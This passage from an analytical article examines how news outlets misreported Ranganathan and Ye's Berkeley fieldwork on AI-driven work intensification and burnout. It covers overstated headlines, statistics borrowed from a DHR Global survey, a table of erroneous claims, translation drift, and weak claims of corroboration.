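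Many reporters kept the qualifications in the text but not the headline. Quiroz-Gutierrez called the research "in-progress", described a single unnamed firm and wrote that AI "could" be burning people out, under a headline about "the workforce". ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* described the study as ongoing, but according to its headline, teams were "now facing" higher levels of burnout. Inshorts mentioned only a higher risk of burnout in its text but wrote in its headline that AI was "causing" it. Quinn, in *AI Hasn’t Killed Overwork*, wrote about "a midsize US tech firm" under a headline about AI making overwork worse in general.

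Gizmodo ran one of the most lurid headlines, describing work habits that "sound hellish", but it placed them in "a heavily AI-pilled workplace" and called the research a case study in the text. Landymore's very similar headline for Futurism, *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*, referred to workplaces in the plural.

A few outlets were more careful. Axios kept "could" in its headline, and India's Madhyamam kept "may" in *AI use at work may increase burnout and lower quality*. In Germany, heise's *Study* referred to "interim results" and research "still in progress". FlowingData (2026), a data and charts site, wrote that Ranganathan and Ye "are studying" workloads and qualified its summary of their findings with "so far it seems". A student summary on Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), an Eastern Michigan University course site, also called the research ongoing.

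Axios worded its headline carefully, but its summary presented task expansion, blurred boundaries and multitasking as three ways in which AI "increased productivity". Ranganathan and Ye presented them as forms of intensification. Sending a prompt at lunch, for example, adds work, but the researchers published no measurements of whether it made anyone more productive.

Fortune weakened its qualifications within a month. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that AI could cause burnout. In March, Rogelberg wrote that the heavier workload "subsequently led to more burnout" and reduced efficiency in the long run, neither of which the study established. Rogelberg also changed the advice. Ranganathan and Ye had suggested batching non-urgent notifications, but Rogelberg wrote that they recommended confining AI work to one block of the day to counter brain fry, a term from Boston Consulting Group's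 study.

### Borrowed numbers and other errors

The most misleading error was crediting Ranganathan and Ye with burnout statistics they never reported. *AI Burnout Is Real*, an article on the career-advice site The Interview Guys, cites the Berkeley research for the claim that 62 percent of associates and 61 percent of entry-level workers reported AI-related burnout, compared with 38 percent of top executives. At a company of 200 people, 38 percent of top executives might be only three out of eight.

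The figures come from *The Burnout Problem Leaders Can't Ignore*, by the talent advisory firm DHR Global, and are the shares of people at each level who say burnout reduces their engagement with their work. They are not rates of burnout, because someone can be burned out and still feel engaged, and they aren't limited to burnout caused by AI. DHR Global (2025) announced its survey on 18 November 2025, almost three months before the Berkeley article appeared.

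The same survey put overall burnout at 83 percent. The Interview Guys reports that figure as the share of workers in the Berkeley study who said AI had increased their workload. The opening post on tianpan.co correctly credits the 83 percent to DHR, but attributes the figures for associates and executives to the Berkeley study "by month six". *AI Was Supposed to Save You Time. It's Burning You Out Instead* credits those figures to TechCrunch, and also claims that reports of burnout, anxiety and decision paralysis spiked by month six at the company in the Berkeley study.

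These mistakes matter more than a wrong job title because they appear to fill the largest gap in the evidence. A reader who doubts that 40 interviews can reveal a burnout problem may be persuaded by a percentage for each level of seniority.

Other writers used the study to support their own ideas. TechSpective (2026) treated it as "the ethnography for" the writer's "AI Tax", which includes switching between tools, reconciling their output and cleaning data. TechRound quoted an executive at Informatica, a data-management company, on the "AI Verification Tax", the time employees lose to checking AI output they can't trust. The executive recommended well-governed data, which Informatica helps its customers achieve. Engineers at the company studied did spend time correcting AI-assisted work, which gives some support to the idea of a checking burden. But much of the extra work there came from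 people choosing to do more, which better data wouldn't prevent.

The Tom's Hardware article *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows* was detailed but contained several mistakes. The table compares some of its claims, and claims made elsewhere, with what Ranganathan and Ye reported.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
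| Harvard researchers did the study | TechRound; similarly Tom's Hardware and Inshorts | Both authors are at Berkeley, and a Harvard magazine published their article |
| They followed or tracked 200 employees | Small, TechSpective, ITPro | The company had about 200 employees, and the researchers did more than 40 interviews |
| Work changed "once AI was introduced" | ITPro | No observations from before staff had AI |
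| Burnout spiked in month six | tianpan.co, *AI Was Supposed to Save You Time* | No monthly figures and no burnout scores |
| Burnout offset any productivity gains | Small | A warning about the future, with no measurement of either |
| The study's hypothesis proved accurate | Tom's Hardware | No fixed hypothesis at the start, as Ye told Counts |

Even Willison made the easy mistake of calling the research a "study of 200 employees". The phrase suggests that there were 200 individual records, which would be a much firmer basis for percentages than the fieldwork provides.

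Retelling the finding in other languages may have changed it further. Jacobs says the researchers warned that companies could turn into "factories for burnout". English-language reports that quote the article at length don't include this phrase, so a journalist may have coined it. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, from Canada, gets the dates and methods right but describes employees slipping in small tasks "during dinner". Ranganathan and Ye wrote "lunch", so the change moves these tasks from the workday to the evening. It probably arose because *dîner* means lunch in Quebec French.

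heise ends its summary of the researchers' advice with the thought that finding a new balance takes time and discipline. This closely matches the last sentence of Willison's post, which gave Willison's own opinion. A programmer's comment on the study thus seems to have become part of the study within a few retellings.

### Why matching headlines are not replication

By autumn, journalists were presenting the study alongside other research. In November, Tech Times UK combined it with ActivTrak's analysis under a headline about AI users working up to 90 minutes longer a day. The line directly below the headline gave Berkeley's account of people taking on more tasks, which made that account look like the explanation for the 90 minutes. Tech Times UK was more careful in the body of the article, where it called the Berkeley study "separate research" and noted that ActivTrak had not shown that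 AI caused the longer days.

Neither study can confirm the other's main result, because Ranganathan and Ye didn't count hours and ActivTrak's software can't detect whether someone has taken over a colleague's task.

Some articles collected evidence much more loosely. *AI Was Supposed to Save You Time* describes "a flood of data all pointing the same direction". It cites a Wellhub poll of more than 5,000 employees, 90 percent of whom had experienced burnout symptoms in the past year, but this result, as reported, does not concern AI. It also cites a ManpowerGroup survey in which AI use rose while workers' confidence with technology fell, but confidence with technology is not a measure of burnout. Later, the same article cites a survey of 301 healthcare professionals, 60 percent of whom said ChatGPT had *reduced* burnout.

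Some coverage grouped the Berkeley study with other results unflattering to AI, although such results can contradict one another. In Australia, ACS wrote in its magazine, Information Age, that the Berkeley findings "corroborate similar studies" and then mentioned the experiment in which programmers felt faster with AI but took 19 percent longer. If AI slows people down, it doesn't save them time to fill with extra tasks. Landymore likewise added the Berkeley study to a "growing body of evidence" against AI's promised productivity gains, alongside research in which most companies saw no meaningful growth in revenue. But the staff Ranganathan and Ye describe took on more work and moved faster, which is hardly evidence against higher output.

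The Straits Times did a better job of pairing the Berkeley study with other research. Jennifer Jordan cited research on 136,000 American workers, in which those most exposed to AI worked an extra 3.4 hours a week, but she pointed out that this research did not prove AI was causing burnout.

None of these articles cites a replication, in which researchers would repeat the fieldwork at another company and could find that work had not intensified there. Retellings of the same article add no new evidence, however many countries they appear in, because they all describe the same 200-person company.

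Separate studies can agree because they share a weakness. If busy people are more likely to use AI, for example, activity logs, surveys and fieldwork could all link AI to overwork it didn't cause.

### Commentary and dissent

No other researcher appears to have published a detailed critique of the study as of December 2026. Most of the commentary came from journalists and practitioners. Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who work through their breaks also lose contact with colleagues, which matters as much to their working lives as the work itself. Timesheets and task counts would not show this loss.

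Gizmodo questioned how far the findings apply beyond technology companies. Startup employees who own shares might welcome a faster pace because they could become rich if the company succeeds. A hospital receptionist or school administrator would gain little from taking on other people's jobs and working through breaks. This is a reasonable objection to generalizing about how people feel about intensification, but it leaves open whether AI would intensify a receptionist's work at all.

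An anonymous commenter on tianpan.co, who claimed to work at a company growing from 50 to 120 engineers, made the most specific challenge to the study's account of causes. The commenter suspected that the company in the study was also going through major changes, and that AI had made an existing shift in people's roles more visible rather than causing it. The commenter wrote that earlier moves to cloud computing and to microservices (software built from many small, separate programs) had also overloaded people until new norms emerged.

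Another poster replied that those technologies had changed what engineers build, while AI changes how fast others expect them to build it. An engineer can finish learning a new system, but expectations of speed can keep rising. The difference is real, but the reply doesn't address the point about the company's own circumstances.
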